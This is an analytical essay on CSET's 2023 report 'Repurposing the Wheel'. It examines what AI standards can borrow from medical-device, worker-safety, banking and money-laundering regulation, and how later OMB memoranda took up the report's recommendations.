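# "Repurposing the Wheel": CSET's 2023 report on what AI standards can learn from other industries

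## What the report is and how it was made

*Repurposing the Wheel: Lessons for AI Standards* is a workshop report on how to make and enforce standards for artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in November 2023. Its authors are Mina Narayanan, Alexandra Seymour, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren. Narayanan, Frase and Elmgren worked at CSET on ways of assessing AI systems. Seymour came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which ran the workshop with CSET.

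"Repurposing the Wheel" mainly argues that people who write AI standards don't have to start from scratch. Other fields have already had to decide how much testing a risky product needs, who oversees the inspectors, how to help small firms that can barely afford to comply, and how to keep rules current as technology changes. The report examines banking, worker safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices, and draws six findings and eleven recommendations for AI. It mostly borrows the offices, checks and review cycles that developed around requirements such as bank capital ratios, rather than the specific numbers.

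### Standards, and how anyone knows that a firm meets them

A standard is an agreed rule, specification or procedure for a product or process, meant for repeated use. For example, LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a private American standard for green buildings, sets targets for water use, bicycle parking and carbon emissions from building materials. Some standards only define a unit, such as the kilogram, but the ones relevant here describe an approved way of doing something. A standard can be voluntary or legally binding, and its status can change. LEED began as voluntary, and the US government later made it a baseline for its own buildings.

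Conformity assessment means showing that a product or firm meets a standard's requirements, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. BSI, the British national standards body, does this for medical devices, and charged about $280 an hour to audit quality management when Narayanan and colleagues checked its prices. In certification, an outside organisation, called the certifier, examines something against a standard, such as a building against LEED, and confirms in writing that it complies. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers so that they all apply a standard in the same way. The UK Accreditation Service has accredited several schemes for monitoring carbon emissions. Narayanan and colleagues warn that without accreditation, firms can shop around for the most lenient certifier, and certificates gradually lose most of their meaning.

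AI had few settled standards in 2023, and "Repurposing the Wheel" gives two reasons. People do not agree on what counts as AI, so it is hard to agree on what to measure. The technology also changes quickly, and its risks depend on the application, so a standard for one type of model may soon be obsolete, and a rule that suits online shopping will not suit a weapons system. The report responds by pointing to the extensive experience with standards in other fields. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000. This is a fair answer to the problem of definitions but a weaker one to the problem of speed, because several of the fields the report studied are themselves slow.

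### The working group

CSET and CNAS convened a working group that met five times between July and October 2022. Its members came from universities, companies, nonprofits, and US and international government organisations, and most had already worked on AI, for example in testing, risk management or defence. Invited speakers presented the cases and the group discussed them. The speakers named in the report include a financial-services lawyer, a BSI director for the built environment, a physician from the University of California, San Francisco, a former official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a safety executive from the waste and recycling industry. None of these five is listed with a cybersecurity post, although cybersecurity was one of the cases.

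The group wanted to apply insights, successes and cautionary tales from the five fields to AI, understand the possible approaches to developing AI standards, and generate ideas for future ones. For each field, the organisers tried to work out how much time and effort each step of standard-setting takes, who has to be involved, and where things had gone well or badly. In the last session, the participants identified common themes, which became the basis for the report's findings and recommendations.

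The five sessions covered five cases and a synthesis, which left roughly one session per field. "Repurposing the Wheel" gives no general rule for choosing the cases beyond saying that their standards are well established. It explains the choice only for cybersecurity, which shares many of AI's difficulties but has more mature rules, guidance and professional training. The report is not based on a systematic literature search, and some of its evidence comes from presenters' remarks, such as the observation that banks usually choose the riskiest end of a permitted range for debt. It also does not test whether any lesson transfers to AI. Its doubts about transferring the FDA's practice of clearing new devices by comparison with old ones, for example, rest on what is known about AI systems.

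The choice of industries also limits the lessons the report can draw. Banking and green buildings are not safety-critical in the engineering sense. A bank failure can do enormous damage, but it can't be prevented by testing a component until it breaks. These two cases offer some lessons about incentives, public pressure and coordination, but few about how to establish that a complicated machine is safe. The report leaves out aviation, which has a long record of certifying such machines.

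### Findings and recommendations

| Finding | Recommendation | Case behind it | Body addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment should cover how dependencies between systems create systemic risk | 1. Track the interdependencies of AI systems in critical infrastructure | Banking, cybersecurity | Infrastructure owners and operators |
| | 2. Require agencies to identify risks from dependencies between their AI and other entities | Banking, cybersecurity | Office of Management and Budget (OMB); White House science office |
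| 2. Testing and re-approval should match the risk and follow changes over time | 3. Set thresholds for stricter testing of military AI | Medical devices | Department of Defense |
| | 4. Set up processes for re-testing changed systems, and share them | Medical devices | US agencies |
| 3. Compliance help prepares smaller firms for regulation | 5. Create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office | Worker safety | Congress |
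| 4. Third parties can remove barriers to making and meeting standards | 6. Commission a study on accrediting those who certify AI | Green buildings | OMB |
| | 7. Set up funds for access to standards, whistleblower protection and anonymous risk reporting | Worker safety | Professional organisations |
| 5. Governance without regulation can support safety | 8. Open G7 talks on an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak money-laundering controls | Banking | US government |
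| | 9. Build an online portal for technical developments that affect standards | Cybersecurity | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| 6. Coordination and regular checks keep standards effective | 10. Hold biannual summits on how standards fit together and how well they work | Worker safety, cybersecurity, green buildings | Standards bodies |
| | 11. Support testbeds that monitor whether AI standards work | Worker safety, cybersecurity, green buildings | NIST |

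The green building example also supports finding 5, since developers adopted LEED before any law required it. As the last column shows, eight of the eleven recommendations call for action by some part of the US federal government, so their prospects depended heavily on who was running the government.

### The executive order and the OMB memoranda

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contains more than 100 provisions on the safe development and use of AI. Two days later OMB, the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, published draft guidance on agencies' own use of AI. The draft, *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023), would require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer.

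The working group had met a year earlier. According to CSET, the workshop and many of the recommendations were complete before the order came out, and Seymour had finished her part in May. The authors evidently revised the text afterward, since recommendations 1, 2, 4, 6 and 11 all refer to the order or the draft.

Recommendation 4 closely follows OMB's draft, which proposed that people review an agency's rights- or safety-impacting AI at least once a year and after significant changes. Narayanan and colleagues repeated this and added that agencies should write down the kind, number and size of changes that make a new test necessary, and tell other agencies. They also recommended that NIST study how small successive changes affect safety, to give these thresholds some basis.

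Recommendation 2 builds on a line in the draft that told agencies to "assess the possible failure modes of the AI and of the broader system". "Repurposing the Wheel" recommends that OMB explain what this means for dependencies. Agencies would work through scenarios in which a supplier or a downstream application fails, plan responses for AI tightly coupled to other systems, and decide in advance when to override, recall or shut down a system.

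OMB took comments until 5 December 2023 and received 208 written submissions, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). On 28 March 2024 it issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum included the yearly review, with renewed testing in real-world conditions each time. It also included a new provision for OMB to help agencies share templates and technical information on testing, which is close to the second half of recommendation 4. OMB attributes the idea to "many commenters". The memorandum included less of what CSET had asked for on dependencies. Agencies had to test components that relied on the AI as well as the AI itself, but OMB kept the line about failure modes word for word, without adding the detail that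 recommendation 2 had asked for.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Brookings points out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* that this did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under the order. M-24-10 stayed in place for another ten weeks. Three days after the revocation, Executive Order 14179 directed OMB to revise the memorandum, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB still had to provide guidance of this kind because Congress had required it in the AI in Government Act of 2020.

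On 3 April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a new memorandum numbered M-25-21. The White House (2025) announced it together with a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22. M-25-21 replaces M-24-10's separate categories for rights and safety with a single category, "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as people's rights, health or access to services, or on critical infrastructure. Agencies had a year to adopt the minimum practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

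Much of recommendation 4 remains in these practices. Agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it. In their impact assessment, they must schedule periodic reassessments and specify what reassessment and testing will follow a significant modification. After deployment, they must monitor changes in the system, its data and the context of use. However, each agency now chooses its own interval instead of following a fixed yearly minimum, and must test and review a system already in use only "where feasible".

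Vought's definition of a significant modification leaves another gap. It covers an update, to the AI or to its conditions of use, that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Read literally, this applies to one update at a time, so twenty small updates could each fall below the threshold and still add up to a different system. "Repurposing the Wheel" drew this concern from medical devices and made recommendation 4 in response. Only the periodic reassessment would catch such a change, at whatever interval the agency has picked. The council of chief AI officers must promote shared templates and technical resources, but agencies have no explicit duty to tell one another what triggers a re-test.

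Recommendation 2 has been followed less closely. M-25-21 does not require agencies to map dependencies between AI systems, or between their AI and its suppliers and downstream users. The line about the failure modes of "the broader system" is gone. The required impact assessment covers purpose, data, effects on privacy and civil rights, reassessment, cost, independent review and a signature accepting the risk. The only part of the proposal that remains is a requirement for a suitable fail-safe, when practicable. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, so it does little for recommendation 3, on military testing.

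M-25-21 still appeared to be the reference point in the autumn of 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had revised its internal AI directive, adding language on sharing code and models that follows the memorandum. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions. M-25-21 allows waivers of the minimum practices but requires a written, system-specific risk assessment, yearly recertification and, where law and policy permit, a public summary. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that the department's waiver rule sets no expiry date and requires no independent review by its privacy or civil rights offices.

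Bowman's other objection applies directly to recommendations 2 and 4. He argues that when agencies share models, one office will use a system that another built, tested and reviewed for a different mission, and the original privacy and civil rights analysis may no longer fit. M-25-21 nominally covers this case, because a significant change of context or purpose counts as a significant modification and should trigger a reassessment. But an office that improves or repairs a shared model would also need to know who else depends on it, and the memorandum has no provision for tracking this.

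## Two fields with a regulator: medical devices and worker safety

Recommendation 4 is based on the concern that small changes add up. This concern comes from medical device regulation, where the FDA has spent fifty years deciding how much a product may change before it needs retesting.

### How a device reaches the market

Congress set up the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The FDA has since classified about 1,700 generic types of device, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. A manufacturer begins by finding the type its product belongs to. A device's class depends on what it is for and how much harm it could do.

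Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as elastic bandages. These are subject to general controls, which require the maker to register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and label the product properly. About 74% of Class I devices need no submission before sale. Class II covers devices for which general controls are too weak but the FDA knows enough to add special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III covers devices, such as pacemakers, that sustain life, are implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk. These normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

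FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a new device starts in Class III by default. Most makers want it in a lower class, and the usual way to get there is to show that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The maker files a 510(k), named after a section of the law, at least 90 days before sale. FDA reviewers first check whether the two devices have the same intended use. If they do, the reviewers compare materials, design, energy source and other features. If these differ significantly, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that passes goes into the same class as its predicate.

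Some novel devices have no predicate but carry only modest risks. The De Novo route, described in FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, puts such a device in Class I or II if general or special controls are enough to keep it safe. Without this route, the device would go through the same process as a pacemaker.

### Predicate creep

In a hypothetical case, a company makes a heated blanket for patients recovering from surgery and thoroughly tests the first version at 38°C. Reviewers accept each later version if it runs within one degree of the one before. The tenth version runs at 47°C, hot enough to burn skin in long contact, even though each version met the reviewers' rule.

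Narayanan and colleagues describe predicate creep as happening between approvals. They say a maker can modify a device repeatedly without reapproval, provided that no single modification changes its technological characteristics or raises a new concern. This is imprecise, because in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) the FDA tells makers to compare the device, at every change, with the version in their most recently cleared 510(k), and to file again once the cumulative effect is large enough. If the FDA had cleared only the first blanket, a maker following this guidance would compare version five with version one and find a gap of four degrees. The guidance is not binding and makers do the comparison themselves, so gradual changes can still add up without review.

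Clearance itself leaves more room for a device to drift from its original design. Once the FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the baseline for the next one, and competitors can cite it too. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) defines predicate creep as this cycle of repeated clearances. More frequent re-approval of AI systems would not stop this kind of drift if each review compared a system only with its previous version.

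Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009, and found 50 distinct devices under 15 product codes. The FDA gives each code to a group of devices with similar uses and technology. The ancestors include freezing probes, ultrasonic shears and a positioning system filed under operating tables. A new code in the chain means that the use or the technology changed, so looking for new codes is a quick way to search a large family tree. However, a device can be very different from its ancestors and still be safe.

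The DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, is a clearer case of harm. Lefkovich and Rothenberg, citing earlier research, write that it combined three features, each taken from a different device thought to be safe. It reached the market without a clinical trial of the combination and was later recalled because it shed particles.

Outsiders can rarely check such chains in full. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 back through 771 links, covering 477 meshes in all. Some chains could not be traced further because the public file did not identify the predicate. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* notes that the scientific evidence for equivalence was not public, although the law required it to be.

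"Repurposing the Wheel" also oversimplifies Class III when it says that the highest-risk devices must always undergo testing, however similar they are to existing ones. Class III types that were on sale before the 1976 law can go through the less demanding 510(k) process until the FDA orders otherwise. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, showing that the FDA reviewed 342 Class III submissions through this process between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228.

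The workshop's presenters mentioned one proposed remedy, a ban on predicates more than ten years old. The FDA considered something similar in 2018, when nearly 20% of clearances relied on predicates that old (American Hospital Association, 2018). According to Muoio, in *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway*, the agency was considering whether to publish a list of devices or manufacturers that used them, or to retire old predicates, which might have required Congress to act. Narayanan and colleagues doubt the idea because older devices tend to be simpler, better understood and less often recalled. An age limit also would not prevent creep. In the blanket example, every predicate could be a year old, and the limit would eventually exclude the thoroughly tested original, the only comparison that would expose the drift. Later draft guidance from the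 FDA recommends four practices for choosing a predicate but does not change the legal test.

### Why AI fits the comparison badly

Narayanan and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that substantial equivalence can work for AI. Developers continually revise models, through fine-tuning or learning in use, so a model may stop resembling whatever it was compared with. The effects of changing training data or model size are poorly understood, so it is hard to tell whether a revision creates a new safety concern. And two systems that look equivalent before deployment can behave differently in different settings, even if their design stays the same. "Repurposing the Wheel" concludes that equivalence may hold only roughly, and only for systems not yet exposed to real operating conditions.

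The first reason is the easiest to deal with, because a rule that always compares the current model with the last fully tested one works for any number of revisions.

The second is harder, because under the FDA's system makers must judge in advance whether a change could significantly affect safety. With hardware they often can, because the threshold above which an electric current can electrocute someone, for example, is known. Some software changes are also easy to judge. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the FDA's draft guidance on software treated a security update that affects nothing else as minor. A change that could create or modify a hazardous situation would probably require a new 510(k). A developer who has retrained a diagnostic model may not know which of these applies until they have tested it.

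The third reason is the most serious, since a rule triggered by changes to the product doesn't apply when only the hospital's patients have changed. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy because it isn't a reportable event. The FDA has begun to address this. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses plans for detecting shifts in data after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

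In practice, the FDA has used substantial equivalence for nearly all AI devices. By June 2026 it had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and *AEGIS* explains that their models are generally locked once they reach the market. So the FDA has managed to apply the old test to AI largely by keeping AI devices as fixed as ordinary ones.

### Testing by risk, and testing again

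Recommendation 3 applies the idea of risk classes to the US Department of Defense. The department usually decides how rigorously to test a system based on how it buys the system or what the system costs. A programme with procurement costs of at least $3.065 billion, in 2020 dollars, counts as major and gets more test planning, resources and oversight. Cost used to be a reasonable proxy for importance, but it is a poor one for AI, because a cheap program that misclassifies objects or gives commanders bad advice can do great harm. Narayanan and colleagues therefore want AI-specific triggers for stricter testing.

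"Repurposing the Wheel" does not specify what the triggers should be. They could be based on the intended use and the harm a failure could cause, as the FDA's classes are. That works for a pacemaker, which has one use. But a general-purpose model might summarise reports one day and help select targets the next, so it would have to be classified by use, and someone would have to notice when the use changed.

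Recommendation 4 calls for written triggers for re-testing. It also calls for agencies to introduce new features gradually, because larger models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted. The FDA's documents suggest a more exact rule than the report's, which is to measure change from the last full test and to keep some tests fixed from the beginning. Measuring from the last full test addresses drift between one test and the next, while the fixed tests address drift that builds up over several rounds of testing, as happened with the blanket.

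### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA handles updates to AI devices mainly through the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device application and may later make the changes it describes without filing again. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts of the plan: a description of the permitted modifications, a protocol for making and checking them against preset acceptance criteria, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

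One example is Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, which came to market by the De Novo route with a plan for updates already authorised. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity (how well it detects the disease) and specificity (how well it rules the disease out). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the update was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

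The fixed overall targets protect against creep, because the tenth update must meet the same targets as the first. The subgroup check is weaker because a non-inferiority test normally tolerates a small loss, so a subgroup could lose a little accuracy at every update while the overall figure stayed above its target. Comparing subgroups with the original version as well would keep these losses from adding up.

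These plans cover only changes a maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses an EU proposal to adopt them for medical devices and notes that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. The plans have also been slow to arrive. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA began with a discussion paper in 2019 and issued its landmark guidance in August 2025.

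### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of these events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

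The study's survival estimates also show that recalls happen more often in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in that year, and another 4.8% over the next four years. These estimates allow for short follow-up, which might otherwise exaggerate the pattern because many AI devices are new and a new device can only have an early recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices to August 2024 and counted 43 recalled. The raw figures again favour clinical evidence:

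| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank once the statistical model accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, against 2.1% of standalone software, so some of these recalls may have little to do with the AI. The two studies also draw on largely the same list of devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

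AI devices also don't have an unusually high recall rate overall. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 had been recalled, though many of them had been on sale for longer than the AI devices. Even the stricter route to market doesn't prevent recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 28,556 devices, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared by comparison with an existing device. The FDA reserves premarket approval mostly for dangerous devices, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two routes, but it does show that many problems are still found after sale when a device has had a clinical trial first.

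Evidence about predicates is thinner. The scoping review reports that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate under recall at the time, and that devices whose predicates had a history of recalls were more likely to be recalled later. This suggests that devices can inherit faults, which is a different problem from drift. In 2010 the FDA noticed that devices citing more than five predicates seemed to have more adverse reports. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates* later attributed this at least partly to three devices, and concluded that the agency's data were too limited for a reliable answer. None of these studies measures how far a device has moved from its last thoroughly tested ancestor, so the case that drift causes harm still depends on individual histories such as the hip implant's.

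### Advisers and inspectors

The lessons from worker safety are about how a regulator can help firms comply as well as punish them. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 to set and enforce workplace safety standards, and 22 states run their own OSHA-approved programmes.

OSHA assigns advice and enforcement to different staff. Its compliance officers inspect workplaces, usually without notice, and issue citations and fines. Its compliance assistance specialists run seminars and workshops for small businesses, trade associations and union locals. Narayanan and colleagues argue that firms cooperate more readily when the person advising them can't fine them.

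Under the consultation programme, state governments send consultants to smaller businesses free of charge. The consultants identify problems but do not report violations to enforcement staff. OSHA suspends enforcement inspections until the case closes, and the firm must correct the problems by then. A small factory can therefore admit that a machine lacks a guard without risking a fine, provided it installs the guard.

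According to the report, the specialists carried out more than 6,200 outreach activities in the 2022 fiscal year, affecting 2.7 million people. These figures measure effort, and the report gives none on whether inspections or consultations reduced injuries. Simply comparing firms that ask for advice with those that don't would not settle the question, because the firms that ask may already be more careful.

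OSHA is a poor model for speed. Its rulemaking has seven stages, and the presenters said it can take 10 to 12 years. A GAO study found that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Establishing that a new standard is needed can take over three years, and workers or businesses almost always challenge published standards in court as too lax or too strict. The process is this slow even though OSHA standards are not meant to be novel and draw heavily on what consensus bodies have already written. An AI standard would have less to draw on, and the systems it covered might be several generations old by the time it took effect.

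### Help for small firms

Recommendation 5 is to start helping businesses with compliance before AI regulations exist. Congress would create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Department of Commerce, perhaps within the US Commercial Service, which already works with American businesses. The office would hire technical experts, build relationships with companies and work out its procedures. Other agencies could copy it once regulations existed. The report cites an EU impact assessment which found that a small business could face costs of a couple of hundred thousand euros for one high-risk AI product if it had to set up a quality management system from scratch.

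The financial case for helping small firms is good, but the analogy with OSHA is weaker than it looks. OSHA's consultation is attractive partly because it holds off inspections. An advisory office with no enforcement behind it has no inspections to suspend, and until there are binding rules, it can only advise on voluntary guidance or guess at future requirements. By contrast, the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk already had a law to explain when it opened in October 2025.

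Complete separation between helping companies and regulating them may not be necessary either. The FDA reduces most of its fees for qualifying small businesses and lets makers ask for feedback before they apply, even though it also decides whether their products can be sold. A small company with an AI diagnostic tool can already get this help from the FDA.

Under Recommendation 7, professional organisations would take on three jobs. The first, and the most practical because it needs only money, is to set up funds that help small firms obtain standards. Federal regulations often incorporate private, copyrighted standards by reference, so a firm may have to pay hundreds of dollars to read the rules it must follow, or travel to Washington to see a paper copy. Membership of the American Society of Safety Professionals costs $180 a year and includes access to industry standards, and the report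 presents this kind of pooling as a model.

The second is to protect whistleblowers who report breaches of AI standards. The OSHA precedent for this is weak. The report says that the consultation programme lets private contractors write up possible violations and, as intermediaries, collect workers' complaints anonymously. But elsewhere it describes the programme as a service for businesses that want to improve, which would make it an odd channel for complaints about an employer. A professional association can offer whistleblowers advice or pay for a lawyer, but only a law can forbid employers to fire them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of advanced AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

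The third job is to collect reports of AI risks that nobody can trace to a particular company, and to share the findings at least in summary. Firms would be more willing to let their staff take part, and the reports would cover problems missing from the existing AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. But outsiders could do much less with these reports. Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues could link recalls to missing clinical evidence only because the FDA's records name the device and its maker. A hospital could learn from untraceable reports that a type of failure was common, but not whether the system it had just bought was one of those failing.

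## Three fields that rely on international or voluntary standards: banking, cybersecurity and green buildings

Most of the standards in banking, cybersecurity and green buildings come from bodies that, unlike the FDA and OSHA, cannot enforce their own rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision depends on national regulators to put its standards into force, NIST's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, and LEED belongs to a private nonprofit.

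### Scoring a bank by the damage its failure would do

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how supervisors identify banks whose failure would hurt the world economy. The Committee collects figures from the 75 largest banks and a few others, and works out each bank's share of the total for each of 13 indicators:

indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

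The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the final score. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* puts the sample's total exposures at €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, so a bank with exposures of €2,246 billion has 2% of the total and scores 200 for size. If it also has €796 billion of the €26,525 billion in cross-border claims, and €436 billion of the €21,778 billion in cross-border liabilities, it scores 300 and 200 on those indicators, which average 250. The other three scores in this example are invented:

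| Category | What the Committee measures | Example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities outstanding | 130 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets in custody, underwriting, trading volume | 600, reduced to 500 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 60 |

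The Committee caps substitutability at 500 because in 2013 it found that this category was affecting the results more than intended. With the cap, the example bank averages 228. A bank that scores 130 or more is normally classed as systemically important, and one that scores between 130 and 229 must hold extra common equity worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). Without the cap, the example bank would score 248 and have to hold 1.5%. The score measures only how much damage a bank's failure would do, so a very safe bank can still score highly.

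Recommendation 1 adapts this idea to AI. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would develop measurable indicators of how their AI systems depend on other systems. Narayanan and colleagues suggest two: use across jurisdictions and the availability of substitutes. Operators would publish the indicators in profiles, which are versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework written for a particular use. NIST or another agency would later standardise the metrics across sectors. The report gives no formula, but a grid operator might record which of its functions rely on a given model and how many hours it would need to switch to another.

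An electricity company doesn't know how many water utilities use the same model. The model's supplier is the equivalent of the systemically important bank in this analogy, and only someone who collects figures from all the operators can calculate the supplier's share. Recommendation 1 leaves that step for later. It also attaches no consequence to a high score, whereas a bank with a high score has to hold more capital.

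The Basel formula would need changes too. It measures each operator's share of the total, so if every operator doubled its reliance on AI, no score would change even though the total danger would have grown. A cap on substitutability would also hide extreme dependence on one supplier, which is probably the main thing an AI version should detect.

### What firms do with a permitted range

Banking also provided a lesson about standards that leave firms a choice. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has a standard for Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC), the funds that can absorb a big bank's losses when it fails. Narayanan and colleagues describe this standard as a range of debt percentages. A workshop presenter said that banks usually choose the highest permitted ratio of debt to assets because it is the most profitable. The report concludes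 that developers of a standard that allows a range should expect most firms to move to the most profitable end.

According to the FSB (2015), however, the final standard set a minimum of 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022, along with a second minimum based on the bank's total exposures. The Bank of England has explained the 16% as 8% for the capital a failing bank must be assumed to have lost and 8% to replace it. The "range" may come from the 2014 proposal, which Mondaq summarised as a minimum of 16–20%. The final standard does contain a range of 75–90% for the share of loss-absorbing funds that a group must place in advance with its major subsidiaries, but the authorities set that share, according to the FSB's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019).

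The presenter's remark about debt is also hard to reconcile with TLAC. Much of TLAC is debt that authorities can cancel or convert into shares when a bank fails, so a bank with more of it can absorb more losses. The presenter may have meant ordinary borrowing, which other Basel rules limit.

The general lesson is still plausible, since the cheapest way to meet a minimum is to stay just above it. The FSB's review found that every bank then subject to the standard met or exceeded the minimum, but this doesn't show how many did no more than meet it. Anyone writing an AI standard that permits error rates between 1% and 5% should ask whether they could accept 5% from every developer.

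They could also reward firms for doing better. The FSB describes a Swiss scheme that sets requirements well above the international minimum and offers a rebate of up to 4.3 percentage points to banks that make themselves easier to wind down. Even with the full rebate, a bank must still meet the international minimum.

### Naming countries, and perhaps companies

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Three times a year it publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. Countries on the grey list are under increased monitoring while they fix the problems. The FATF asks its members to apply enhanced due diligence, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on the black list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)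 reports that the black list in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma, with countermeasures against the first two.

Bulgaria's case shows how a country gets off the grey list. In October 2023, Bulgaria made a high-level political commitment to reform (FATF, 2026). In June 2026, the FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its action plan and that inspectors should visit to check that the reforms had begun and would last. Bulgaria left the list that October, three years after making the commitment. Vietnam stayed on the list and received a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

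The pressure on a listed country comes partly from banks. According to Newsroom America, the US Treasury's financial crimes office tells American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies. A listing can therefore make routine payments slower and more expensive for the country's honest businesses as well as criminals.

"Repurposing the Wheel" calls the FATF's lists effective and cites the FATF's own count, in which 72 of 98 listed countries (73%) had made reforms and come off. But the FATF both wrote the standards and judged the reforms. The count doesn't compare listed countries with similar unlisted ones, some of which may have reformed anyway, and it measures completed action plans rather than the amount of money laundered. It does show that most listed governments eventually do what the FATF asks, which is impressive because the FATF can't fine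 them.

Recommendation 8 is that the United States open talks in the G7 on an equivalent for AI. The grey list would name companies and countries that had "engaged in questionable conduct around AI" and subject them to closer monitoring. The black list would name those with a documented history of unsafe behaviour and resistance to changing it, including any that routinely deploy harmful AI products.

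Listing companies as well as countries would make this body very different from the FATF. The FATF evaluates a country against published standards and agrees a plan with its government, which can change the law. "Questionable conduct" is not a standard, and a company listed on that basis would have good grounds to object, perhaps in court. G7 governments would also have to agree to list some of their own most valuable firms. The FATF relies on banks to act on its lists, and an AI list would need large customers to do the same. Narayanan and colleagues say that such a body could draw attention to decisions about buying AI, but they don't propose requiring anyone to check the list.

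A list that named only countries would be easier to defend. It could name governments that fail to supervise AI developers on their territory, and those governments could then deal with the companies under their own laws. The G7 would first have to agree on what counts as adequate supervision.

### How flaws spread through software

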